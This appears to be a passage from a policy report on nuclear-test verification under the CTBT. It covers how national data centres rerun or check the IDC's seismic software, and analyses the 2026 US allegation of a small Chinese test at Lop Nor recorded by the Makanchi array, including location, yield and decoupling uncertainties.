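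The Australians also compared the suite's automatic list with their own earthquake catalogue, which they treated as correct. The two contained similar numbers of earthquakes, and the automatic locations were within two degrees (roughly 220 kilometres) of the reviewed ones. That is accurate enough to alert an analyst but much too imprecise to show whether an event happened at a test site.

Later work at the same centre extended the comparison to magnitudes. Spiliopoulos, Hoyles and Nikolova (2023), in *Australian National Data Centre Experience with the use of NDC-in-a-Box Software*, calculated magnitudes with the IDC's formulas and compared them with those in the IDC's bulletin. They judged the suite a potentially reliable verification tool. Nikolova, Nadri and colleagues (2025), in *NDC-in-a-Box (NIAB) results of work in Australian NDC*, repeated the comparison with a newer version and reached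 a similar conclusion. The centre's staff had worked with the software for years, so a new centre would probably have more trouble telling a flaw in the software from a mistake in its own setup.

### Why the waveform software lags behind

The mismatch exists mainly because much of the IDC's own waveform software dates from the 1990s or early 2000s, before anyone planned to run a copy in dozens of other countries. The IDC has been working on a replacement since 2011. In *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data*, Arnal, Zachar and colleagues describe the old code as brittle, expensive to maintain and increasingly difficult to update. Their stated aims include aligning the IDC's operations with NDC-in-a-Box. They expect work on the new analysts' program to continue until 2028, so a close match for all the waveform software is probably several years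 away.

Two member states have supplied important parts of the replacement. NORSAR, the research institute that runs Norway's national data centre, gave the IDC a new program for threshold monitoring. This technique estimates the largest event that could occur at a given place and time without the network detecting it, which helps check a government's claim that nothing happened. The IDC's older version, a mix of Fortran code and scripts from the 1990s, displayed hourly averages, while the Norwegian version shows a value for every ten seconds. The IDC received a prototype in December 2021, accepted the donation in January 2025 and put the program into internal operation the same month.

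The American contribution is larger. The United States was already paying Sandia National Laboratories to build a new system for its own national data centre, and the IDC needed many of the same functions. *Geophysical Monitoring System (GMS) for IDC Re-engineering* (Harris, 2019) describes how the United States decided to release the common parts as open-source software. The first release, in December 2018, did very little, and outsiders could not build a working program from it. The second was to include instructions and a system anyone could run, but with simple versions of the algorithms and no settings for the IDC. The IDC has adapted later releases to its own needs, and by July 2025 experts from 25 national data centres had tried the new analysts' interface.

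The open code, which any state or outsider can read, removes the obstacle that the IDC faced in 2000. But the American releases are generic, and as the Wonju example showed, code alone is not enough for a rerun. States will still need the IDC to keep supplying its settings.

An American laboratory is writing much of the IDC's future waveform software, and an American company develops Geotool under contract. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, develops the DTK tools and also designs the country's nuclear warheads. A state that mistrusts these countries has more reason to want the source code and to keep some tools of its own.

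### What no copy can repeat

A state could not rerun the Reviewed Event Bulletin even with a perfect copy of every program, because the bulletin depends on analysts' decisions. The IDC measures the differences between analysts. During a trial in September 2024, its analysts produced a series of bulletins. *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline* (Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) describes how the CTBTO chose three of them at random and compared them with a baseline bulletin prepared by an experienced team. Two programs matched the events in each bulletin with those in the baseline and counted the events that appeared in only one of the two. They also compared the areas within which each version placed an event.

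The comparison used two measures, precision and recall, that a national data centre could use just as well. Suppose the experienced team finds 100 events and the ordinary bulletin lists 95, of which 90 match. Precision is the share of the bulletin's events that the experienced team also found, here 90 out of 95, or about 95%. Recall is the share of the experienced team's events that the bulletin contains, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. A state that reanalyses a day's data with its own staff can calculate the same figures against the IDC's bulletin. If it also knows how much the IDC's own analysts typically differ from one another, it can tell whether its disagreement with the IDC is unusual.

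Better software could at least make the analysts' decisions visible. According to Harris, the American system aims to keep a history of how each result was produced and to let testers replay an analyst's actions. An early version already kept previous versions of each detection. If the IDC shared such a history with states, a national centre could follow the analyst's steps on the Wonju trace and find the one it disagreed with. This would narrow a dispute about an event to, say, a single arrival time, though the judgement itself would still not be repeatable.

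### When every copy has the same flaw

A rerun repeats any mistake in the program, so a perfect match might do some harm if governments treated it as an independent check.

The IDC's history shows that this is a practical concern. When its staff compared Global Association with the newer NET-VISA, Global Association missed considerably more events. NET-VISA also found a few that the analysts had overlooked. A state that had rerun Global Association on the same recordings would have missed the same events as the IDC, so the two sets of results would have agreed completely.

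Changing the program does not always remove the common error, because different programs can share an assumption. Global Association and NET-VISA use essentially the same model of how fast seismic waves travel. Suppose the model gives a speed of 8 kilometres a second under a certain region, but the true speed is 8.2. Waves from an event 800 kilometres from a station would arrive after about 97.6 seconds instead of the predicted 100, so both programs would place the event about 780 kilometres away, 20 kilometres too close. Data from other stations would correct some of the error, but not all of it if the model is also wrong along their paths. The treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so a 20-kilometre error could put the true site outside the inspection area.

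Copies of NET-VISA can also share errors that come from its training. The program learns from the analysts' bulletin, so if analysts regularly misjudge signals at a particular station, it may learn to do the same. It also assigns a higher probability to events in places with many past earthquakes. Its designers gave every place on Earth some probability, since a nuclear test could happen where the ground is normally quiet. They had to judge how much probability to give quiet places, and every copy with the same settings relies on that judgement.

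Reruns are still useful to a state that suspects the secretariat of political bias, since it may mainly want proof that nobody in Vienna tampered with the list. If a state suspects the method, it needs a different check, and the suite gives it some ways to do one. It can lower the detection threshold, replace NET-VISA with Autoloc, or have an analyst go through the trace in Geotool.

A state can also use data that the IDC does not have. The Australian centre runs the IDC's detector and NET-VISA on stations of its national seismic network as well as on IMS stations, and Wang and colleagues describe a way to prepare such stations for NDC-in-a-Box. The extra stations can reveal a location error that would not show up in the IMS data alone, but a flaw in NET-VISA itself would still affect the result.

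The strongest protection against errors in the IDC's software is software from a separate source. Finland's national data centre has used its own programs to analyse radiation spectra, so an error in the IDC's programs need not appear in its results. Sandia has also published LocOO3D, a location program that can use a three-dimensional model of wave speeds in the Earth. Any state can now use it to check the IDC's locations. The IDC is considering adopting LocOO3D, which should improve its locations, but the program would then no longer provide an independent check on them. The same will happen with other tools as the IDC and the national centres move to common software. Improving reruns and doing independent reanalysis require the same small number of seismologists, and the CTBTO's plans mainly support the reruns.

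### Sending a program to Vienna

A state may also have its own program installed at the IDC. Paragraph 22(b) of the Protocol limits this right to "reasonable efforts" by the IDC, and to properties of signals or events that the IDC's Operational Manual does not include.

A state might believe, for instance, that the ratio of P-waves to S-waves in a certain frequency band separates mine blasts from earthquakes in its region better than the IDC's criteria do. It could write a program to calculate this ratio, and the IDC would run it on the data as they came in. This would suit a country with one or two good seismologists and no computing centre, because it could apply its method to the network's data without first copying them all. The program would also use all the IDC's data, including any that had arrived late.

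However, the provision covers only new properties, so a state could not use it to make the IDC run an alternative version of a magnitude that the centre already calculates. The state would have to run that on its own computers. This limit is still uncertain, because the manual has not been formally approved. The IDC could also argue that a large or badly written program would take more than reasonable efforts.

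Norway and the United States gave the IDC software for its own use, so the results belong to the IDC and reach every signatory with the IDC's authority. The output of a program under paragraph 22(b) is instead the state's own product, and other governments can give it whatever weight they like.

The state also has to trust the IDC to run the program as written, but it can check this more easily than it can check the IDC's own lists. It wrote the code and settings, and it can request the same Wonju waveform, run the program at home and compare the results.

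## When states and the data centre read the same data differently

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The evidence it made public was a few minutes of ground motion recorded that day by a seismic station in Kazakhstan, part of the CTBTO's network. The station had picked up a small signal from the direction of Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. The CTBTO's secretariat in Vienna had the same recording and would not call the event a nuclear test. Norway's national data centre also studied the signal and could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

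### Accusation and replies

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He said China hid its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. He gave no time of day, location or seismic data.

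CTBTO (2026) published a reply from Robert Floyd, its executive secretary, the same day. Floyd said the IMS can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. He said the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020, the date of the reported tests "in the hundreds of tonnes", and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this. On 11 February, China's foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

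On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 UTC. The station, Makanchi, is a primary seismic station of the IMS, and Reuters (2026) puts it 720 kilometres from the test site. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Yeaw saw very little chance that the event was anything but "a singular explosion". He would not estimate the yield or say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

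In later CTBTO statements that day, Floyd instead said that the IMS had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 9:18 UTC, and he gave approximate coordinates for each. Both were far below 500 tonnes, so nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Yeaw repeated the case at the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February, the date given in a briefing by the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026). This time he called the event a "probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, the Star Tribune reported. That is a weaker claim than he had made six days earlier. China's ambassador rejected it the same day.

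Floyd first reported nothing that looked like a test, then eleven days later gave the locations of two events. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the reason for the change unclear and suspects some contact between Washington and the secretariat, because the second statement came on the day of Yeaw's talk. A more precise time may be enough to explain the change. On 6 February the secretariat had a date and a claim about hundreds of tons. By 17 February it had the minute, and an analyst who knows the minute can accept a faint signal that nobody would pick out of a whole day of noise.

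Floyd's two statements are compatible if read strictly, since two tiny events are not explosions of hundreds of tonnes. But the first was easy to misread. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, searched several geological databases, found no seismic event at the site that day, and quoted Floyd's first statement as further confirmation, although the signals were already in the CTBTO's archive.

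### Why the bulletin had no entry

The pair is missing from the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, found only one event in the bulletin for the area around Lop Nor that day, a magnitude 3.87 earthquake at 10:38 UTC. Ivan Kitov, who knows the IDC's methods well and co-wrote the manual chapter by Coyne and colleagues, also measured how much the bulletin normally misses in this part of Asia.

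He counted the region's events from 2003 to 2025 by magnitude, more than 5,000 in all. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so the counts should rise steadily as the magnitude falls. They do down to about magnitude 4.0, but below that they fall increasingly short of the trend, so the bulletin must be missing a growing share of real events. A signal of magnitude 2.75 is about 18 times weaker than one of magnitude 4.0.

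Makanchi could record such a weak signal partly because it is an array, a group of seismometers spread over a few kilometres. Adding their traces together with the right delays strengthens a signal that reaches all of them and partly cancels the noise, which differs between sensors. In theory the gain is the square root of the number of sensors, so an array of 16 is four times as sensitive as a single sensor. Kitov notes that the gain is lower in practice.

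However, an event enters the bulletin only if the IDC gives it enough statistical weight, which depends mainly on how many primary stations recorded it and how well. A signal that is clear at only one station will normally not qualify. Every station picks up blasts, passing trains and small local tremors, and listing them all would make the bulletin useless. The rule also means that a perfect rerun at a national data centre would have found no event at 9:18 either.

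The 500-tonne figure therefore describes what the network can do reliably with its usual method. CTBTO says that the designers aimed for about one kiloton and that better technology has since halved this. Going much lower with the same method would take, for example, a significantly larger network. In April 2026 Floyd told reporters that his organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

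### Searching for a familiar shape

The ordinary detector flags a sudden rise in the strength of the signal. Kitov used waveform cross-correlation, which compares the shape of the signal with the recording of a known event, called the template. A program slides the template along the trace one sample at a time. At each position it multiplies each template value by the trace value next to it, adds up the products, and divides the total by the square root of the template's sum of squares times the trace's sum of squares. The result is 1 for a perfect match of shapes, about 0 for no similarity and −1 for the same shape upside down.

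A small example shows why this helps with weak signals. Suppose a template has the values 2, −1, −3, 2. A stretch of trace with the values 1, −0.5, −1.5, 1 is half as strong, but its correlation with the template is exactly 1. Another stretch, with the values 2, 3, 1, −2, is as strong as the template, but its correlation is about −0.33. The method would report the weak stretch and ignore the strong one. According to Kitov, it can lower the detection threshold by a factor of about ten, and when IDC analysts reviewed the automatic lists in earlier studies, they ended up with 50 to 70% more events than the bulletin contained.

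When Kitov did his reanalysis, the news had given only a date for the alleged test. He could not tell whether it was in UTC or local time, so he processed the data from 21 to 23 June. His search area, from 38 to 45 degrees north and 84 to 93 degrees east, includes both places Floyd later named. He chose 76 events from the bulletin as templates and allowed each station about one detection a minute. The program formed an event when detections from different stations fitted a common origin to within two seconds.

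The program found 30 events: 12 on 21 June, 12 on 22 June and 6 on 23 June. One matched the 10:38 earthquake in the bulletin, although the program put it some distance away. Most of the others were in places with a record of mining or frequent earthquakes, and 20 of the 30 happened between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC. Earthquakes don't cluster in working hours, so Kitov suspects that most were mine blasts or other industrial activity. The signals at 9:18 UTC fall in the same part of the day, which fits a deliberate explosion slightly better than an earthquake. But the timing can't distinguish a mine blast from a weapons test, and an earthquake would often fall in those hours by chance.

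The result is weak evidence about the alleged test. Software alone produced the list, and Kitov writes that analysts would still have to review it. He does not say whether any of the 12 events of 22 June happened at 9:18, which was not yet the time in dispute when he wrote. His system would probably not have formed an event from a signal at a single station either, because it also weighs the contributing stations.

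The templates are the other difficulty. When the stations are within about a thousand kilometres, a template only recognises events within several kilometres of its source, because waves from more distant events take a different path and arrive with a different shape. If each of the 76 templates covered a circle with a radius of ten kilometres, together they would cover about 24,000 of the roughly 580,000 square kilometres in the search area, or about 4%. China's last declared test was in 1996 and Kitov's catalogue starts in 2003, so none of his templates can be a recording of a declared Chinese nuclear test.

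A government with old recordings of those tests could detect smaller explosions. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which estimates that templates from known test sites might reveal new underground explosions of a few tons or less. A state with a long archive can therefore learn more from the same IMS data than one that joined the system recently.

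### Two places from one station

Analysts usually locate an event by combining arrival times from several stations. A single array can estimate the location by itself, because it can measure the event's distance and direction.

The distance comes from the time between the arrival of the P-waves and that of the slower S-waves. If P-waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and S-waves at 4.5, waves from 720 kilometres away arrive after 90 and 160 seconds, a gap of 70 seconds. An error of one second in the gap shifts the result by about ten kilometres. The direction comes from the delays between sensors, as at an infrasound station. *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025* (2026) likens an array to a directional antenna that can also separate waves by their speed.

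Measuring the direction of a weak signal precisely is hard. Suppose two sensors are two kilometres apart. A wave arriving four degrees off a right angle to the line between them reaches one about 0.017 seconds before the other, less than the time between two samples at 40 samples a second. Seismologists can still measure such delays by matching whole waveforms across many sensors, but noise quickly makes the measurement unreliable. At a distance of 800 kilometres, four degrees is about 56 kilometres on the ground.

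Floyd's two locations, 40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E, are about 59 kilometres apart. Makanchi lies north-west of both, and the line between the two locations runs south-west to north-east, roughly across the path of the waves. So an error of about four degrees in the measured direction of one signal could account for most of the separation. The second signal was probably harder to measure because it arrived only 12 seconds after the first, when the ground was still moving. Floyd gave no margin of error and placed the events only "in the vicinity of" these points.

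The earthquake at 10:38 the same day shows how far apart two centres can place the same event. EMSC (2020), a European earthquake centre, located it with 17 stations and published its last update within 40 minutes. The IDC's bulletin used 19 P-wave arrivals. The two locations are about 44 kilometres apart, mostly in the east-west direction, where the EMSC's estimate was least certain. Since two centres with many stations can disagree by that much about a stronger earthquake, a gap of 59 kilometres between two faint signals doesn't prove that they came from separate sources.

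If accurate, Floyd's coordinates would rule out a single explosion followed by the collapse of its own cavity, because both would happen in the same place. They would also put both events more than 100 kilometres from the former test site, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) points out. Yeaw placed the event at the test site, and *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, puts the epicentre beneath it. According to Liang, Norway's NORSAR wrote on 19 February that the signal came from the region of Lop Nor but that nobody could determine the exact location. NORSAR's statement fits the evidence best. Floyd's coordinates come without margins of error, so they are a reason to doubt Yeaw's location but do not refute it.

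Monitoring experts ran into the same problem before the treaty existed. In June 1995, during a trial of the future system, the experimental data centre reported an event of magnitude 3.4 about 100 kilometres west of Novaya Zemlya, the Russian islands with a nuclear test site. But NORSAR's *The seismic event on Novaya Zemlya 13 June 1995* (1996) notes that the margin of error in its location was so large that the event could also have been on land.

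### What the waves reveal about the cause

The IDC's screening program looks for several signs of an explosion, including a high ratio of P-waves to S-waves. The ratio is high because an explosion pushes the rock outwards on all sides at once, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, and this sideways movement produces strong S-waves.

NORSAR found a high ratio in the Makanchi recording. In the 19 February release that Liang quotes, it described "strong compressional waves compared to shear waves", which can be consistent with an explosion. It added that natural earthquakes can produce similar patterns, especially when only one station has a good recording, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and could still have come from a natural event.

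A single station is a problem because an earthquake does not send out its waves equally in all directions. In some directions it sends strong P-waves and hardly any S-waves, so a station there records an earthquake that looks like an explosion. Seismologists can average out this effect if they have stations on all sides, but not with Makanchi alone. The rock between the source and Makanchi may also have weakened the S-waves more than the P-waves.

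A weak signal also makes the P/S ratio uncertain. Suppose the P-wave at a station averages 35 units, the background noise averages 10, and no S-wave stands out from the noise. The S-wave could have any size up to about 10 units. An analyst can tell that the ratio is at least about 3.5, but not whether it is 4 or 40.

Yeaw's comparison with past explosions and earthquakes is the right kind of test, and it has worked for larger events nearby. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waveforms of a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site resembled earlier earthquakes in the region more than China's nuclear tests. But several stations recorded that event, and its amplitude was roughly 100 times that of an event with magnitude 2.75. Earthquakes and explosions are both plausible at Lop Nor. A map published with *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*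 (Dengler, 2026) shows natural earthquakes of the 1990s alongside the last ten Chinese tests.

Yeaw also said that the signals pointed to a "single fire explosion" and were not typical of mining. Mines usually fire rows of charges a fraction of a second apart, which can leave a pattern in the waves. If he is right, this counts against an ordinary mine blast but does not exclude a natural earthquake or one large chemical charge.

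Even a proven explosion might not be nuclear. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) suggests that the United States might have mistaken a powerful conventional blast, or a treaty-permitted experiment with no chain reaction, for a nuclear explosion. Conventional blasts happen at such sites. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Detecting radioactive gas or particles could settle the question, but Osugi noted in March 2026 that nobody had announced detecting any.

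### How large, if it was a bomb

Converting a magnitude into a yield requires assuming how well the explosion was coupled to the rock. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes for an explosion packed tightly into rock. SWP reports a State Department estimate of 10 tons. Both are close to the rough figure of tens of tons that Dando gave Brumfiel.

If China set off the device in a cavity, the true yield would have been larger than the estimates, by a factor that depends on the rock and the cavity. Kitov cites chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities that reduced the signal by a factor of 5 to 10. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang summarises, gives factors of 20 to 40 for cavities in hard rock and a record of 70 in a salt dome. Multiplying the estimates by these factors gives a wide range of possible yields.

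| Setting | Reduction | Signal of 3 tonnes | Signal of 10 tonnes | Signal of 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly packed in rock | None | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | 15 to 30 | 50 to 100 | 75 to 150 |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 60 to 120 | 200 to 400 | 300 to 600 |
| Salt dome, best case on record | 70 | 210 | 700 | 1,050 |

One weak signal is thus compatible with a yield of anything from 3 tonnes to a kiloton. Experts also disagree about the geology. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor well suited to decoupling because it is a salt lake, while Liang points out that China tested there in granite and other rock. The evidence about China's own tests favours the figures for hard rock.

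SWP takes the middle of the table, 200 to 400 tons, and argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is that high only if the event was a decoupled explosion, and the main reason to think it was is the suspicion of a nuclear test. A 10-ton chemical charge packed in rock would produce an equally strong signal.

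SWP's other argument is that the second signal, 12 seconds after the first, could have come from the collapse of a cavity left by an underground explosion. This would reconcile Yeaw's single explosion with Floyd's two events. But Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, which reprints part of an article by Richard Stone in *Science*, notes that pairs of small shocks can also be earthquakes. Decoupling also works best when the cavity walls hardly move, so a collapse would be a sign that something had gone wrong. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive.

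### What remained in dispute

Access to the raw data quickly settled several facts. After 17 February the US government, the CTBTO and NORSAR all accepted that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded signals at 9:18 UTC, that they came from the wider region of Lop Nor and that they were very small. Any signatory could request the recording from Vienna, so nobody had to take Yeaw's word for the signals. China has the same right and could have published its own analysis, but according to SWP it rejected the allegations without convincingly explaining the event.

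The recording did not settle whether there were one or two sources, exactly where they were or what caused them. Reanalysing it will probably not change that, because the missing information would have to come from stations in other directions. SWP writes that national stations also recorded the event, but does not name them, while Osugi reports NORSAR's finding that only the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan did. If other recordings exist, publishing them would do more to settle the case than another study of the Makanchi data. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows near its own test site in Nevada.

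Satellite images also provide new evidence. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant changes. That counts only slightly against a test, since the site is large and a small test deep underground might leave no visible trace. The United States may have secret evidence that would settle the question. PISM considers it a sign of high confidence that authorised members of Congress have not disputed the intelligence assessments, but other governments cannot reanalyse the secret evidence without access to it.

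### What a state can do with its own result

A state that has reached its own judgement can ask the IDC's experts for a technical analysis of the event, and the analysis would still count as the state's own product. Article IV of the treaty would give the state two main routes for acting on its judgement.

The first is consultation and clarification, in paragraphs 29 to 33. A state should first try, whenever possible, to settle its concern directly with the other state or through the organisation. It can itself send China the 48-hour request for an explanation, or have the director-general or the Executive Council send it. Washington could have asked what happened at 9:18, and China could have named a mine, offered recordings from its own seismic stations or said that it had no record of an explosion. Such an answer might be false, but it would give other states something specific to check.

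The second route is an on-site inspection, set out in paragraphs 34 to 67. A request may rest on national technical means, so a state does not need the IDC to agree that an event was suspicious, or even to have listed it in the bulletin. That would matter here, because the bulletin has no entry for this event. The Executive Council has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. A state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for it and may lose the right to make others, so a government has a reason to check its analysis first.

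The uncertain location would have caused trouble even then. The Protocol allows an inspection area to be no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. Floyd's two points are 59 kilometres apart, so no single area could include both, and the test site is further away still. The United States would have had to choose a place, probably using satellite images or other intelligence.

It would also have had to act soon after the event. Inspectors would look for radioactive gases that seep up from an underground nuclear explosion, such as xenon-133, which has a half-life of about five days, and argon-37, which has one of about 35 days. By February 2026, nearly 60 argon-37 half-lives after June 2020, practically none of that gas would have remained. Inspectors could still have looked for drilling, tunnels or longer-lived substances. PISM concludes that the time that has passed and the lack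 of inspections make the dispute hard to resolve objectively.

Neither route is open until the treaty enters into force. Until then, the treaty does not oblige any state to answer a request for clarification, and there is no Executive Council to vote on an inspection. Ratification by the United States and China alone would not bring the treaty into force.

Osugi mentions a third tool, the confidence-building measures in paragraph 68, under which China might have prevented suspicion by announcing large chemical explosions in advance. The measures would probably not have helped in this case, because they cover explosions of 300 tonnes or more, and a chemical blast of only 3 to 15 tonnes could have produced the signals at Makanchi.

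Governments can still voluntarily take the steps the treaty would require. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants the United States to start technical talks with China and Russia on measures to detect and deter very small tests. Rodgers and Bermudez propose mutual visits to the test sites in Nevada, at Lop Nor and on Novaya Zemlya. According to SWP, the Biden administration had already invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

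The United States has instead used its result to support its own policy. DiNanno raised the alleged test while explaining President Trump's October 2025 order to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. SWP adds that the American moratorium has a clause allowing a return to testing if another state tests, so the allegations might provide a legal justification. The United States would not need the agreement of the CTBTO, or of any other state that has examined the Makanchi recording, to invoke that clause.

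## How many states can do the analysis

The public argument about the Makanchi recording rested mainly on analyses from Washington, Vienna and Norway. Every other signatory had the same right to request the recording and check those analyses. The CTBTO's published figures on accounts, data centres and training courses are a fairly good guide to how many states could have opened the recording, but a much poorer guide to how many could have interpreted it.

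### From a right to a result

A state that signs the treaty has a right to the data and can receive them through a Secure Signatory Account. It needs a national data centre to work with the data regularly, and it needs staff there to check the IDC's findings, who can reanalyse a recording and defend a result that differs from the IDC's.

| What the state has | Number of states | Date of the figure |
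|---|---|---|
| A right to the data | 188 | 2026 |
| Authorised users with access | 153 | August 2025 |
| A designated national data centre | 143 | October 2022 |
| A centre that analyses independently | No official count | – |

The 153 states with access had about 2,000 authorised users, according to CTBTO's background document, and 34 signatories had no access. Two years earlier, CTBTO (2023) reported about 1,760 users in 146 states and 40 states without access. The later figures average about 13 users per state, but some states certainly have far fewer active users. Both documents mention states that have access but make limited use of it, without giving a number.

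In a speech to data-centre staff in Toledo, Floyd said that 43 of the 186 signatories had not designated a centre (*Statement by Dr Robert Floyd Executive Secretary*, 2022). According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), about 25% of signatories, or roughly 46 states, lacked an account, a centre or both. Since 43 lacked a centre and about 40 lacked an account, these must have been largely the same states.

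The annual report for 2025 gives no total for data centres, but there were probably between 143 and 160 at the end of that year, unless other states closed theirs. Between mid-2022 and the end of 2025, 17 signatories established or re-established a centre with the CTBTO's help. Adding all of them to the 143 gives 160. Some may already be counted in the 143, though, because they revived a centre they had before, and two of the 17 date from 2022, possibly from before Floyd's speech.

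That figure still counts only designations. A state designates a centre by filling in a form, and a centre can later stop working, as some states had to re-establish theirs. More than 50 centres sent people to the Toledo workshop, the first in four years, and 25 had tested the IDC's new software for analysts by July 2025. Neither figure measures skill, since a good centre may have no travel money and a weak one may attend to learn. But they suggest that the number of centres active in the technical work is much closer to 50 than to 150.

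### National Data Centres for All

Floyd launched the National Data Centres for All programme in mid-2022 to close these gaps. He told the Toledo workshop that many of the states without a centre were developing countries that might not know how a centre would help them and could not afford one. The CTBTO helps these states open an account and designate an institution, trains the staff, and installs computers and software for receiving and analysing data, which it calls a capacity building system. According to the CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*, the equipment is meant for the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. The European Union and Monaco have contributed money.

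| Result since the launch | End of 2022 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States that created or reactivated an account | 2 | 13 |
| States that established or re-established a centre | 2 | 17 |
| States that received equipment | 8 | 19 |

The programme has reached states that could hardly have started this work alone. CTBTO reports that in 2025 the secretariat installed equipment in Djibouti, Eswatini, the Gambia, the Solomon Islands and Yemen, and helped Somalia and Latvia to establish centres. Latvia is a member of the European Union, so poverty can't be the only reason states go without a centre. A government that feels no threat from nuclear testing, and has allies that watch for it, may see little need for one.

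Progress has slowed, with two states setting up centres in 2025 compared with 15 in the previous two and a half years. At least 27 of the 187 signatories must still have lacked one at the end of 2025, and at two a year the last of them would get its centre around 2040.

The figures also don't show whether anyone uses the new centres. An unused account counts the same as one used daily, and a computer may sit idle after its only trained user changes jobs. Training figures don't show use either. Since 1999 the CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 data centre staff and station operators from all 187 signatories, so the total must include people from the 34 states that had no access to the data in 2025.

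The secretariat is aware of the problem and is analysing how much the new centres use IMS data, interviewing their staff, and developing measures of how well its training works. The most useful figure would be the number of centres that produced their own location or magnitude for at least one event in a given year and compared it with the IDC's. Use of the data is easier to count, because users log in through their state's account. The secretariat could presumably publish how many states retrieved recordings each month without disclosing which events interested them.

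### A year at Belgium's centre

Belgium has a functioning national data centre, whose specialists concentrate on radionuclides. In 2023 they reviewed 463 spectra from particle samples in which the IDC had flagged a detection (Belgian National Data Centre, *Summary of activities in 2023*), and in 2024 they reviewed 325 (Gueibe, De Meutter and colleagues, 2025, *Technical and scientific activities of the Belgian Data Centre*).

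The network's 73 particle stations produce about 26,600 spectra a year if none fails. That means the Belgians looked at 1 to 2% of them, or one or two per working day. They judged most of the flagged detections irrelevant to the treaty and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the rest.

They also followed the noble gas stations, which measure radioactive xenon. Nuclear reactors and medical isotope factories release the same kinds of xenon as a bomb, so an analyst has to decide whether the amount, or the ratio between the different kinds, is unusual for that station. The centre identified 6 unusual samples in 2023 and 10 in 2024, and concluded that all of them most likely came from civilian sources.

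A few cases each year take much more work. In 2023 the centre investigated a small amount of iodine-131 on the remote island of St Helena, cerium-144 at several stations in March, and artificial radionuclides that national networks in northern Europe detected in May. In 2024 it investigated many caesium-137 detections in Europe and a rise in the xenon background at Takasaki in Japan. Takasaki has one of the very few xenon systems working in East Asia, and a higher background there makes it harder to notice a small leak from a test in the region.

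A few people can handle the routine workload, but a new centre would find it hard to copy the research behind the judgements. Belgian scientists work on methods for calculating where and when a release happened from several air measurements, and for estimating how large the errors in the weather models may be. They also test porous materials that could trap xenon at nuclear installations before it escapes, which would lower the background xenon level for everyone.

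Even so, the Belgians start their particle analysis from the IDC's flags. They can overrule a flag, but a suspicious spectrum that the IDC failed to flag would probably never reach them by this route. Belgium also works with the Netherlands and Luxembourg on seismic, infrasound and hydroacoustic data, so even a rich country with a capable centre doesn't cover all four technologies alone.

### Practising on invented crises

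Nuclear tests are rare, so most data centre staff have never analysed a new one. Since 2007 Germany's centre, part of the Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources (BGR) in Hannover, has organised preparedness exercises for them. BGR usually bases an exercise on a real earthquake or explosion, so that participants can work with real waveforms, and simulates the radioactive traces. All national centres can join.

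Rizzo, Ross and Gestermann (2023), in *NPE*, describe the exercises as an independent assessment of performance. They are independent in that member states design them, rather than the secretariat.

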